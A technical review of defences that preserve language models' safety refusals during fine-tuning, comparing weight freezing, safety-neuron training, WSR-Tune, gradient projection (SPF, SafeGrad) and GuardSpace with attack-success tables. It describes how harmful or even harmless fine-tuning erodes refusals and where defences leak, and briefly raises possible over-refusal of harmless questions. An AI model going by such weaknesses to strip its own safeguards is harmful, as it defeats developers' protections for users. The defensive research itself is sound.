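Copying the original values back into the frozen weights needs extra memory, about 1.4 gigabytes for a tenth of a 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, but it also undoes any changes to those weights caused by mistakes elsewhere in the code. It has to happen at every step, because if the frozen values are restored only at the end, the other weights will have adapted to the changed values. A quick final check is to confirm that the largest change in any frozen weight is exactly zero.

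### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues ran the first well-known test in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 everyday examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They then counted how many of 100 harmful prompts got an answer without a stock refusal phrase.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
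| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

They concluded that freezing worked only when there were ten examples and more than half of the weights were frozen. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model saved five prompts out of 100.

Freezing weights may fail to protect safety behaviour for a simpler reason than the bypass routes that Wei and colleagues suggest. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of thousands of inputs. If the mask freezes two-thirds of the weights in a row of 4,096, more than 1,300 remain free, and changing any one of them changes the output whenever its input isn't zero.

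The test was also severe. Fine-tuning on a hundred Alpaca examples with nothing frozen raised the attack success rate to 94%, whereas Qi and colleagues, who defined success more strictly, measured 16.1% harmful answers after one pass over the full dataset. Later results suggest that a mask that fails in such a run can still help in a gentler one.

### Freezing a band of layers

Freezing a whole layer avoids the problem of the partly frozen sum, because the layer computes the same outputs from the same inputs as before. Its inputs can still change if earlier layers are training.

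Li, Yao and colleagues froze the band of middle layers they had identified with their scan and trained the rest. They report that, in four aligned models of about 2 to 8 billion weights, this preserved refusal much better than full fine-tuning without hurting performance on the new task, whether the fine-tuning data was harmless or included harmful examples. Freezing the layers also saves computation, because the optimiser doesn't need to keep averages for them.

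They also froze layers outside the band, which did not protect refusal effectively. This control is important because freezing any part of a model limits how much it can change, which alone could account for some of the benefit. The method's weak point is finding the band, which Li, Su and colleagues could not do in the same four models, so a trainer who uses this method should also test freezing layers elsewhere in the model.

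### Training safety neurons before the task

SN-Tune applies the mask in reverse, zeroing the gradients of everything except the safety neurons and training those neurons on refusals. Training takes only one pass over 50 documents, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The robust variant, RSN-Tune, skips neurons that the model also uses for ordinary text. This is meant to make later task training mostly change the skipped neurons and leave the strengthened ones alone.

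Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With RSN-Tune, the attack success rate afterwards was 26.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 41.0% without it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, it was 41.0% instead of 79.0%. A large share of attacks still succeeded on both models. RSN-Tune doesn't mask the neurons during the maths training, so they change whenever the task loss gives them a gradient.

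*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for RSN-Tune in a rerun. The team fine-tuned six models with several defences and measured the average success rate of four kinds of attack: plain requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and three jailbreak methods that reword those requests. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K, the average attack success rate was 20.7% with RSN-Tune and 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on harder maths, it was 55.3% with RSN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

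This comparison may overstate the damage RSN-Tune does, because the models in the ordinary runs seem to have had a full round of extra safety training first. An ordinary run has no other use for safety data, yet the attack score of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 25.9% to 13.9% when Kim and colleagues switched to a different safety dataset. If the RSN-Tune models had only their own light safety stage, which trains at most 1% of the weights, they would have started the maths training with less protection.

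### Freezing safety neurons so that others learn to refuse

SafeNeuron, the method of Wang and colleagues, freezes safety neurons for a different purpose. It tries to give the model spare ones. The training stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

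Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $r(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer $y$ is under the trained model than under the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls as the model increasingly favours the preferred answer relative to the reference. In the safety pairs, the preferred answer is the safe one.

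Wang and colleagues' algorithm masks the gradients of the safety neurons and also sets their outputs to zero while the model trains. Zeroing the outputs is probably the more important step. If the neurons were frozen but active, the model would already prefer most of the safe answers, and training would change the other weights little. With the outputs at zero, refusal mostly disappears, and training has to rebuild it in the remaining weights. A neuron whose output is fixed at zero gets no gradient anyway, so the mask is a second safeguard. Weight decay can still shrink the neuron's weights, but at the paper's settings (a learning rate of 0.000005 and a decay of 0.05) it would shrink them by only 0.25% over 10,000 steps.

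To keep the model from refusing too much, they mixed 30% safety pairs with 70% general ones. They also repeated the cycle on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each time finding the new safety neurons and freezing them along with the old ones. The first round of training brought most of the gain, cutting the number of harmful answers after deletion from 279 out of 313 to 183. The second cut it to 169 and the third to 158.

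The repeated training reduced GSM8K accuracy from 73.6% to 69.0% over the three rounds, a larger drop than the standard errors of about 1.2 points would explain. Accuracy was 71.0% after one round, whereas ordinary DPO without freezing raised it to 78.0%. On the 14-billion-weight model, the two methods differed by only about one point.

SafeNeuron is a way to prepare a model before any customer fine-tunes it. Spare refusal neurons might reduce the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, since more routes to refusal would have to fail at once. But Wang and colleagues tested the models by deleting neurons, and did not train them for a new task.

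### Why the choice of coordinates matters

The partly frozen sum explains why masks on single weights can be so inefficient. A 2 by 2 matrix is enough to show the problem and one way round it. Take a layer that computes $y = Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose that harmful prompts always send the layer the input $x = (1, 1)$, and that the model refuses because the first output is then $3 + 1 = 4$. The new task uses the input $(0, 1)$ and needs the first output to fall from 1 to 0, so training would lower the top-right weight by 1.

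| What the trainer freezes | First row after the step | First output, harmful prompt | First output, task input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Top-left weight | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Both weights in the row | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| The sum of the two weights | (3.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0.5 |

Freezing the top-left weight does nothing here. Freezing the top-right weight would block this step, but it wouldn't stop another task from changing the top-left weight. A mask on single weights has to freeze both to be safe, and then the row can't learn anything. Freezing only the sum of the two weights keeps the harmful-prompt output at 4 and allows half of the task's change. Further steps can complete the change, because the row $(4, 0)$ gives 4 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the task input.

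The sum isn't an entry of $W$, but it becomes one (up to a constant) after a change of coordinates. Let $u_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ be the columns of a matrix $U$. Then

$$\tilde{W} = WU \approx \begin{bmatrix} 2.83 & 1.41 \\ 1.41 & -1.41 \end{bmatrix}$$

The harmful input lies entirely along $u_1$, so the first output for that input depends only on the top-left entry of $\tilde{W}$. Freezing this entry with an ordinary mask has the effect shown in the last row of the table. The mask freezes a quarter of the matrix, whereas a safe mask in the original coordinates would freeze half.

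### WSR-Tune

This is the idea behind WSR-Tune, the method that Kim and colleagues propose. For each weight matrix, they run harmful prompts and their refusals through the aligned model and collect the layer's inputs, one for every token, as the columns of a matrix $H$. The main directions of these inputs give the new coordinates:

$$HH^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{W} = WU$$

Because $U$ only rotates the axes, $\tilde{W}U^{\top}$ equals $W$ and the model behaves exactly as before. The method then scores every entry of $\tilde{W}$ by the size of its gradient on the safety data, freezes the top 10% in each matrix, and trains the rest on the new task. Unlike SNIP's score, this one does not multiply the gradient by the weight, which makes it better suited to freezing. The rotation and the mask stay fixed throughout.

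The gradient formula shows why rotation should concentrate the scores. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_{i,t}$ its $i$-th output there, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{w}_{ij}} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{i,t}}\,(u_j \cdot x_t)$$

Inputs from the safety data have large components along the first few $u_j$ and small ones along the rest, so large gradients tend to be in the first few columns of $\tilde{W}$.

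Freezing $\tilde{w}_{ij}$ keeps the change in row $i$ of $W$ orthogonal to $u_j$. WSR-Tune therefore uses a mask to perform a projection, with a separate protected subspace for each row. In the rotated coordinates, the protected directions are axes, so AdamW's rescaling can't mix them with the others, whereas it can partly undo a projection of the gradient in the original coordinates. Weight decay can still change frozen entries, but at Kim and colleagues' settings it would shrink each one by less than 0.1% over three passes through GSM8K.

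The rotation makes the mask more selective for safety, but the mask still covers part of what the maths task uses. On held-out examples, the frozen directions carried 53% of the squared size of the layer inputs for safety data and 36% for maths problems, compared with 32% and 29% for a mask in ordinary coordinates.

On one Nvidia B200 processor, computing the rotations for Llama-2-7B-Chat took nine and a half minutes, on top of 39 minutes of training. The rotation matrices for this model have about 5 billion entries in total, but multiplying them back into the weights after training lets the finished model run at its normal speed.

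### How much the rotation helps

The most striking results come from a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B (a different model from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat):

| Share frozen | Coordinates | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 53.84% |
| 10% | Ordinary | 33.95% |
| 30% | Ordinary | 21.44% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 18.43% |
| 10% | Rotated | 14.67% |

Freezing a tenth of the rotated entries worked better than freezing half of the ordinary weights. Freezing ordinary weights also helped a good deal, unlike in Wei and colleagues' test. The two experiments differ in the score, the fine-tuning data and the amount of earlier safety training, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

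On Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the safety benefit came from the mask rather than the rotation. After GSM8K training, attack success was 20.78% with nothing frozen, 9.17% with an ordinary mask and 6.90% with a rotated one. Maths accuracy was 41.17%, 40.41% and 38.99%, respectively. Compared with the ordinary mask, the rotated one reduced attack success by 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points.

A gap of that size may be noise. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed, but one of their side experiments gives an idea of how much runs vary. They reran WSR-Tune after reordering each layer's outputs and flipping some of their signs. In exact arithmetic, the same entries would get the same scores and AdamW would take the same steps, but attack success rose from 6.90% to 8.38% and accuracy from 38.99% to 39.95%. Compared with that run, the ordinary mask is less than one point behind on safety and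 slightly ahead on maths. The 19-point gap on the other Llama model is much harder to attribute to noise.

The share of rotated entries that Kim and colleagues froze also made little difference. Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 6.82% with 1% of the entries frozen, and about the same with 10%. It was 5.59% at 20%, 8.07% at 30% and 5.06% at 50%. If freezing 1% gives almost the full benefit, then either refusal is extremely concentrated in the rotated coordinates or something other than freezing is responsible. Rotation alone could contribute, because AdamW follows a different path in different coordinates even when nothing is frozen. A run with the rotation and no mask would show whether it does, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

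Across models, WSR-Tune lowered attack success every time, though in the newer models there was little to lower:

| Model | Task | Attack success, ordinary → WSR-Tune | Task accuracy, ordinary → WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 20.8% → 6.9% | 41.2% → 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | GSM8K | 10.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 8.7% → 6.4% | 21.5% → 22.4% |
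| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 9.3% → 5.6% | 12.1% → 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 3.6% → 2.7% | 67.3% → 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 5.4% → 5.0% | 69.8% → 70.8% |

These figures count any answer that doesn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Scoring the answers with WildGuard, a model that detects refusals, gave similar results on the two Llama-2 models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, WSR-Tune also reduced the attack success rate after training on science questions (from 20.6% to 11.3%), news classification (14.5% to 5.2%) and medical questions (7.8% to 5.5%).

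With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary LoRA adapter reached 25.3% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an attack success rate of 5.8%. Training all the weights with WSR-Tune gave about the same safety but little more than half the accuracy. For that model and task, the ordinary adapter with no mask is the better choice.

Mixing refusals into the training data is a simpler alternative. Adding safety examples equal to 10% of the task data reduced attack success on the same Llama-3.1 model to 6.2%, close to WSR-Tune's 5.6%, with slightly better accuracy. It was less reliable on other models. Attack success was 13.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and rose from 3.6% to 6.7% on Qwen. Using both methods together on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 9.5%, no better than WSR-Tune alone.

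### Masking inside a LoRA adapter

A standard adapter $BA$ starts at zero, so it initially contains no safety behaviour to freeze. Kim and colleagues' LoRA version solves this by moving part of the aligned model into the adapter. It splits each weight matrix into its 16 strongest singular components, which become the starting values of $B$ and $A$, and a fixed remainder. The two parts still add up to the original matrix. The method then rotates the input side, $\tilde{A} = AU$, scores the entries of both factors and freezes the highest-scoring 30% of each.

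This protects less strictly than the full version, because each rotated coefficient of the adapter is a sum of products:

$$(B\tilde{A})_{ij} = \sum_k B_{ik}\tilde{A}_{kj}$$

If the mask freezes $\tilde{A}_{kj}$ but not $B_{ik}$, their product can still change. For example, if the frozen factor is 3 and training lowers the free factor from 2 to 1, the product falls from 6 to 3. To hold a single coefficient fixed, the trainer would have to freeze a whole row of $B$ and a whole column of $\tilde{A}$.

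The LoRA version still reduced attack success substantially where ordinary adapters left it high. The rate fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 21.6% to 3.0% on the 13B model, while maths accuracy dropped by about 3 and 4 points respectively. The largest reduction, from 47.5% to 10.4%, was on a Llama-3.1-8B base model that Kim and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves, and accuracy on that model rose by two points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success barely changed (3.1% to 3.0%), and after news classification on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the masked adapter was slightly less safe than the ordinary one (8.0% against 7.5%).

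Some of these gains may come from the new starting values, since the ordinary adapters started from zero. An adapter with the same 16 components and no mask would be a fairer comparison.

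## Projecting each gradient away from safety directions

WSR-Tune rotates the weights so that a mask can act as a projection. A more direct approach keeps the original coordinates and subtracts the part of each update that lies along safety directions. This approach comes from *continual learning*, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. Researchers in that field call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model that stops refusing harmful requests after maths training is an example.

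### Origins in continual learning

Farajtabar and colleagues proposed the basic method in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019). After a network has learned task A, the method computes and stores the gradients of the network's outputs on A's examples. During training on task B, it removes from each new gradient the part that lies in the span of the stored ones.

The stored vectors are gradients of the network's outputs, while ordinary training follows the gradient of the loss. *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2022) calls this distinction crucial. The loss gradient shrinks towards zero once the network has learned task A, so it becomes a poor guide to what A depends on. Output gradients don't shrink like this, and keeping the outputs fixed protects any loss computed from them. But a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary at every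 position in the text, which is one reason to use a single loss gradient for safety instead.

Before subtracting anything, the program has to convert the stored gradients into directions at right angles to one another. Otherwise it removes any shared part more than once. If it has stored $(1, 0)$ twice, the gradient $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-3, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$.

Storage is the main practical obstacle. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) states that memory use and computation per step both scale with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. Storing 100 gradients for a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, takes 1.6 terabytes.

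*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) avoids this by protecting directions in each layer's inputs. Every row of a linear layer's gradient is a combination of those inputs, so the program can store the inputs' main directions on the old task and keep new updates at right angles to them. This takes far less storage because each direction is only as long as the layer's input.

Related methods keep some of the old data and compute fresh gradients from it. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) traces these methods from Gradient Episodic Memory, which constrains each update using stored examples, to a version that needs less computation and averages the examples' gradients into one. Farajtabar and colleagues assumed that the old data would be unavailable once task B began. Safety is an easier case because a trainer can always keep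 a few harmful prompts with suitable refusals.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the original method is robust to forgetting in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealised setting in which the network is so wide that its output gradients hardly change during training. Their proof therefore assumes the stability that a safety projection needs. Real networks depart from this regime, and they found that the departure matters in practice.

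### Why a small step at right angles is safe

Let $L_s$ be the safety loss, for example the loss on a set of refusals, and let $g_s$ be its gradient at the current weights. If training changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, then

$$L_s(\theta + \Delta\theta) = L_s(\theta) + g_s \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. An ordinary training step is $\Delta\theta = -\eta g$, where $g$ is the task gradient. The first-order change in safety loss is then $-\eta\,(g_s \cdot g)$. If the product $g_s \cdot g$ is negative, the two gradients conflict and the step raises the safety loss.

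Now let $s$ be the safety gradient scaled to length one, and remove the part of $g$ that lies along it:

$$g' = g - (s \cdot g)\,s, \qquad s \cdot g' = s \cdot g - (s \cdot g)(s \cdot s) = 0$$

The first-order term vanishes, and the largest remaining term is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter.

Suppose the model has two weights, the safety gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which already has length one, and the task gradient is $(1, -2)$. Their product is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so an ordinary step would raise the safety loss. Projection gives

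$$(1, -2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$$

and the product of this with the safety gradient is $0.96 - 0.96 = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original step would have raised the safety loss by about 0.01. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, the projected step raises it by 0.0002, about fifty times less.

The projected step still helps the task. Its dot product with the original task gradient is $1.6 + 2.4 = 4$, compared with 5 before projection, so it keeps 80% of the first-order improvement. In general, $g \cdot g'$ equals the squared length of $g'$ and can't be negative. *ONG* (2025), which combines orthogonal gradient descent with a rescaling method called the natural gradient, cites this property as a reason to use projection.

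The derivation applies to one loss at one point in weight space. It doesn't rule out harm to refusals that the safety examples don't represent, and the small second-order terms can accumulate over thousands of steps.

### Where in the optimiser to project

The argument also assumes that the program applies $-\eta g'$ exactly. Adam and AdamW don't, because they rescale each coordinate according to its recent gradients. Suppose the second weight has had small gradients, and the optimiser doubles its share of the step. The update $(1.6, -1.2)$ becomes $(1.6, -2.4)$, and its product with the safety gradient is

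$$0.96 - 1.92 = -0.96$$

Projection had removed a conflict of $-1$, and nearly all of it has returned.

Momentum causes a similar leak if the safety gradient changes during training. The optimiser averages gradients from several steps, each projected to be at right angles to the safety gradient at that step. Their average may not be at right angles to the current safety gradient.

The remedy is to project the update after the optimiser has applied momentum, rescaling and weight decay, just before it changes the weights. In the example, projecting $(1.6, -2.4)$ gives about $(2.18, -1.63)$, whose dot product with the safety gradient is again zero.

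Methods that project only when the gradients conflict should also check for conflict using the finished update. For example, the task gradient $(2, -1.4)$ has a dot product of $+0.08$ with the same safety gradient, so it would pass the check, but the dot product becomes $-1.04$ once the optimiser doubles the second coordinate.

Projecting last may produce an update that no longer lowers the task loss. For example, if the task gradient is $(1, -1)$, the safety direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and the optimiser again doubles the second coordinate, the update before projection is $(1, -2)$. Projection turns it into $(-0.32, -0.24)$. The dot product of this update with the task gradient is $-0.08$, so the step slightly increases the task loss.

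A trainer can avoid this by rescaling the correction as well. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the optimiser's scale factors and $u = Dg$ is the rescaled update, then

$$u' = u - \frac{s \cdot u}{s \cdot Ds}\,Ds$$

is still at right angles to $s$, and without momentum it never raises the task loss to first order. In the example it gives about $(0.20, 0.15)$, which points the right way.

SPF and SafeGrad, two of the main safety methods, are described with plain gradient steps, but their experiments used AdamW. The papers don't specify whether the projection was applied to the raw gradient or to AdamW's update. If it was applied to the raw gradient, AdamW could have reintroduced some of the conflict with the safety directions, and the reported results already include any resulting harm.

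### A subspace fixed before training

The simplest design computes the protected directions once, on the aligned model, and uses the same projection at every step. It needs no safety data during training. WSR-Tune's rotated mask is a version of this design.

A fixed projection blocks movement both ways along each safety direction, so it prevents improvements in safety as well as losses. It may also become outdated as the weights change.

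*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) gives some reason to expect safety directions to drift during fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the directions in its activations that produce refusal. As training went on, harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less. When they estimated the directions again from partly trained models, the directions had moved. Their training used no projection, and they measured directions in the activations, not the weights, so the directions might drift less in a protected run.

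*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It uses projection in reverse, to protect general abilities during safety training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.35% on a hard factual test when the subspace was refreshed every five steps, 1.50% when it was never refreshed, and 1.57% without projection.

### Recomputing the safety gradient at every step

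SPF, or safety-preserving fine-tuning, is the method that Zhang and colleagues built on their finding that a few directions hold most of the safety gradient. It keeps one safety example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a short refusal. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient from the one safety example.
2. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If the total is zero or positive, take an ordinary step.
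3. If the total is negative, find the $k$ strongest output directions $U_k$ of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, and remove them from the task gradient: $G \leftarrow G - U_k U_k^{\top} G$.
4. Update the weights with what remains.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 10 to 20. With 100 or more directions, maths accuracy fell noticeably. One generic safety example worked about as well as a batch of 64, but an example from a single category of harm gave weaker protection against some other categories.

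SPF removes whole output directions from each matrix, far more than the single direction in the two-weight example. The first-order term still isn't exactly zero, because part of the safety gradient lies outside its ten strongest directions, and the task gradient can conflict with that part. If those ten directions hold 85% of the safety gradient's energy, as they did for Llama, the remaining part has $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of its length. The proof that SPF limits the loss of safety assumes an ideal projection that leaves no remainder.

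The table below gives the results after five passes through the training data. The task score is accuracy for the maths problems and word overlap with the correct query for the database task.

| Training data | Model | Attack success before | After ordinary training | After SPF | Task score, ordinary → SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | – |
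| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | – |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% → 84.7% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% → 51.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9% → 80.9% |
| Database queries | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% → 98.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6% → 85.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% | 99.3% → 99.2% |

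On Llama, SPF almost completely stopped the model from learning to comply with harmful requests, and it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points in the separate maths run. One baseline is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give the ordinary result for Qwen on database queries as 21.8% in one table and 27.0% in two others. SPF's benefit is large with either figure.

The harmful runs lasted only about ten gradient steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 64), so SPF had to resist the attack only briefly. A run that combined the maths problems with the harmful examples is a better test because it lasted nearly 600 steps. On Llama, attack success was 97.4% after ordinary training and 0.0% with SPF, and maths accuracy was again 84.9% and 84.7%, respectively. SPF raised the computing time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours.

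### Why safety sometimes ended better than at the start

SPF improved refusal when the fine-tuning data was harmless, although projection is only meant to preserve it. After training only on maths, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict test. SPF removes the safety-related part of a step only when the step would raise the safety loss, so a task gradient that happens to lower that loss is left unchanged.

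If the projection were perfect, the first-order change in safety loss at each step would be

$$-\eta\,\max(0,\; g_s \cdot g)$$

which is never positive. Suppose the product over four steps is $1, -1, 1, -1$. In ordinary training the effects cancel. With SPF the two harmful steps have no effect and the two helpful ones add up, so the safety loss falls by $2\eta$. SPF therefore trains the model on the safety example indirectly, by selecting which task updates to leave alone.

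This also fits the harmful runs, where safety ended very slightly worse than it began. Harmful examples consistently push the model away from refusing, so there would be few steps that improve safety to let through.

Lowering the loss on the safety example makes a stock refusal more likely, so the model might start to refuse harmless questions too. The maths scores show that it doesn't refuse maths problems, but Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some of their other results could therefore reflect either better judgement or a general readiness to refuse. For example, after database training with SPF, an automated jailbreak search called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 12.9% of prompts for Llama, compared with 36.6% for the original model.

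Projecting at every step, regardless of the sign, would help test this explanation. If the conflict test is responsible for the improvement, most of it should disappear.

### Adding a safety gradient as well

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use the same conflict test with a different safety loss. Instead of a fixed refusal, they measure how far the model's predictions on a set of harmful prompts have moved from those of the original aligned model:

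$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. If the task gradient conflicts with the gradient of this loss, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part and then adds some of the safety gradient:

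$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The number $\rho$, which is 1 by default, sets the strength of the addition. SafeGrad makes this addition at every step, whether or not there is a conflict.

Projecting the task gradient before adding the safety gradient gives a different result from adding the two directly. In the two-weight example with $\rho = 0.5$, adding half the safety gradient to the task gradient gives $(1.3, -1.6)$. The dot product of this sum with the safety gradient is $-0.5$, so the step still harms safety. SafeGrad adds the same amount to the projected gradient and gets $(1.9, -0.8)$, with a dot product of $+0.5$. With projection, the step always reduces the safety loss to first order, provided the optimiser doesn't distort it.

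At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, and the divergence used as the safety loss is at its minimum. Its gradient is zero, so SafeGrad has nothing to project against. After the weights have moved by $\Delta\theta$, the gradient is roughly $F\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information on the safety prompts. SafeGrad therefore resists further movement in the sensitive directions where the model has already drifted, without storing $F$.

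Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT with a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. They varied the share of harmful examples and gave the defences 100 safety examples. A safety classifier checked the answers to harmful prompts, and the figures are the percentage of answers it marked as unsafe.

| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
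|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, but it became much less effective as that share rose, while SafeGrad hardly changed. SafeGrad's task accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary training. Averaged over the five shares of harmful data, its unsafe rate was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% without a defence.

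It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the projection, because none of the runs uses the divergence loss without projecting. The added safety gradient could account for much of it. A version of SafeGrad that trains on ordinary refusals had an unsafe rate of 11.7% in the cost comparison, where the full method had 4.4%. That is much better than the 32.7% from mixing in safety examples at the 20% share, but the comparison isn't even, because SafeGrad uses a safety batch at every step, while safety examples are only about a tenth of what the model sees in the mixed data.

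The choice of loss mattered most when safety data was scarce. With only ten safety examples, the unsafe rate was 4.6% with the divergence and 31.5% with ordinary refusals. SafeGrad also increased GPU memory use. Ordinary training used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with refusals used 14.4, and the full method, which also has to run the original model, used 27.7.

Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about whether harmless data causes gradient conflict. Yi and colleagues measured the *cosine similarity* of the two gradients, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. It was 0.02 when the data contained no harmful examples, and fell steadily to −0.16 as the harmful share rose to 100%. They conclude that harmless data causes no conflict. Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative values even for maths and database queries. The two teams used different models, tasks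 and safety losses, and the gradients could still conflict at many individual steps when the average is 0.02. If they rarely conflict on harmless data, SafeGrad's protection there would have to come mainly from the added safety gradient. The results in the table don't test this, because they start at a harmful share of 5%.

### Building the projection into the adapter

A third design puts the projection inside the model, so that an adapter can't make certain changes. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed safety module, computed from safety data, to a LoRA adapter. It also chooses the adapter's starting values to suit the task, and reports better results than other adapter methods on several tasks.

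Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe SaLoRA as projecting the adapter's output away from the original safety features. They are a different team from the one behind SPF, and their own method, GuardSpace, restricts the adapter's input instead. The two arrangements are

$$\Delta W = (I - UU^{\top})\,BA \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta W = BA\,P$$

A projection on the left stops the adapter from changing the layer's output along the protected features $U$, although the adapter can still respond to a harmful prompt. If the projection is on the right, the adapter contributes nothing when the input lies in the space that $P$ removes, but it can change the output in any direction for other inputs.

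To construct $P$, GuardSpace runs 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. It then finds the eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are zero. These directions, the columns of $\hat{Q}$, are at right angles to every collected input, so

$$P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^{\top}, \qquad BA\,P\,X = 0$$

This holds for any $B$ and $A$, so the adapter has no effect on the collected inputs even when AdamW rescales the gradients of $B$ and $A$, carries momentum between steps and applies weight decay. Building the projection into the layer therefore prevents the leak that affects projected gradients. After training, the trainer can merge $BAP$ into the weight matrix, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

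GuardSpace also changes the adapter's starting values. It multiplies each weight matrix by $XX^{\top}$, which magnifies the parts that harmful prompts use most, and splits the result into singular components. It then takes the 128 weakest components, undoes the multiplication, and uses them as the adapter's starting values. The rest of the matrix stays frozen, adjusted so that the model initially behaves exactly as before.

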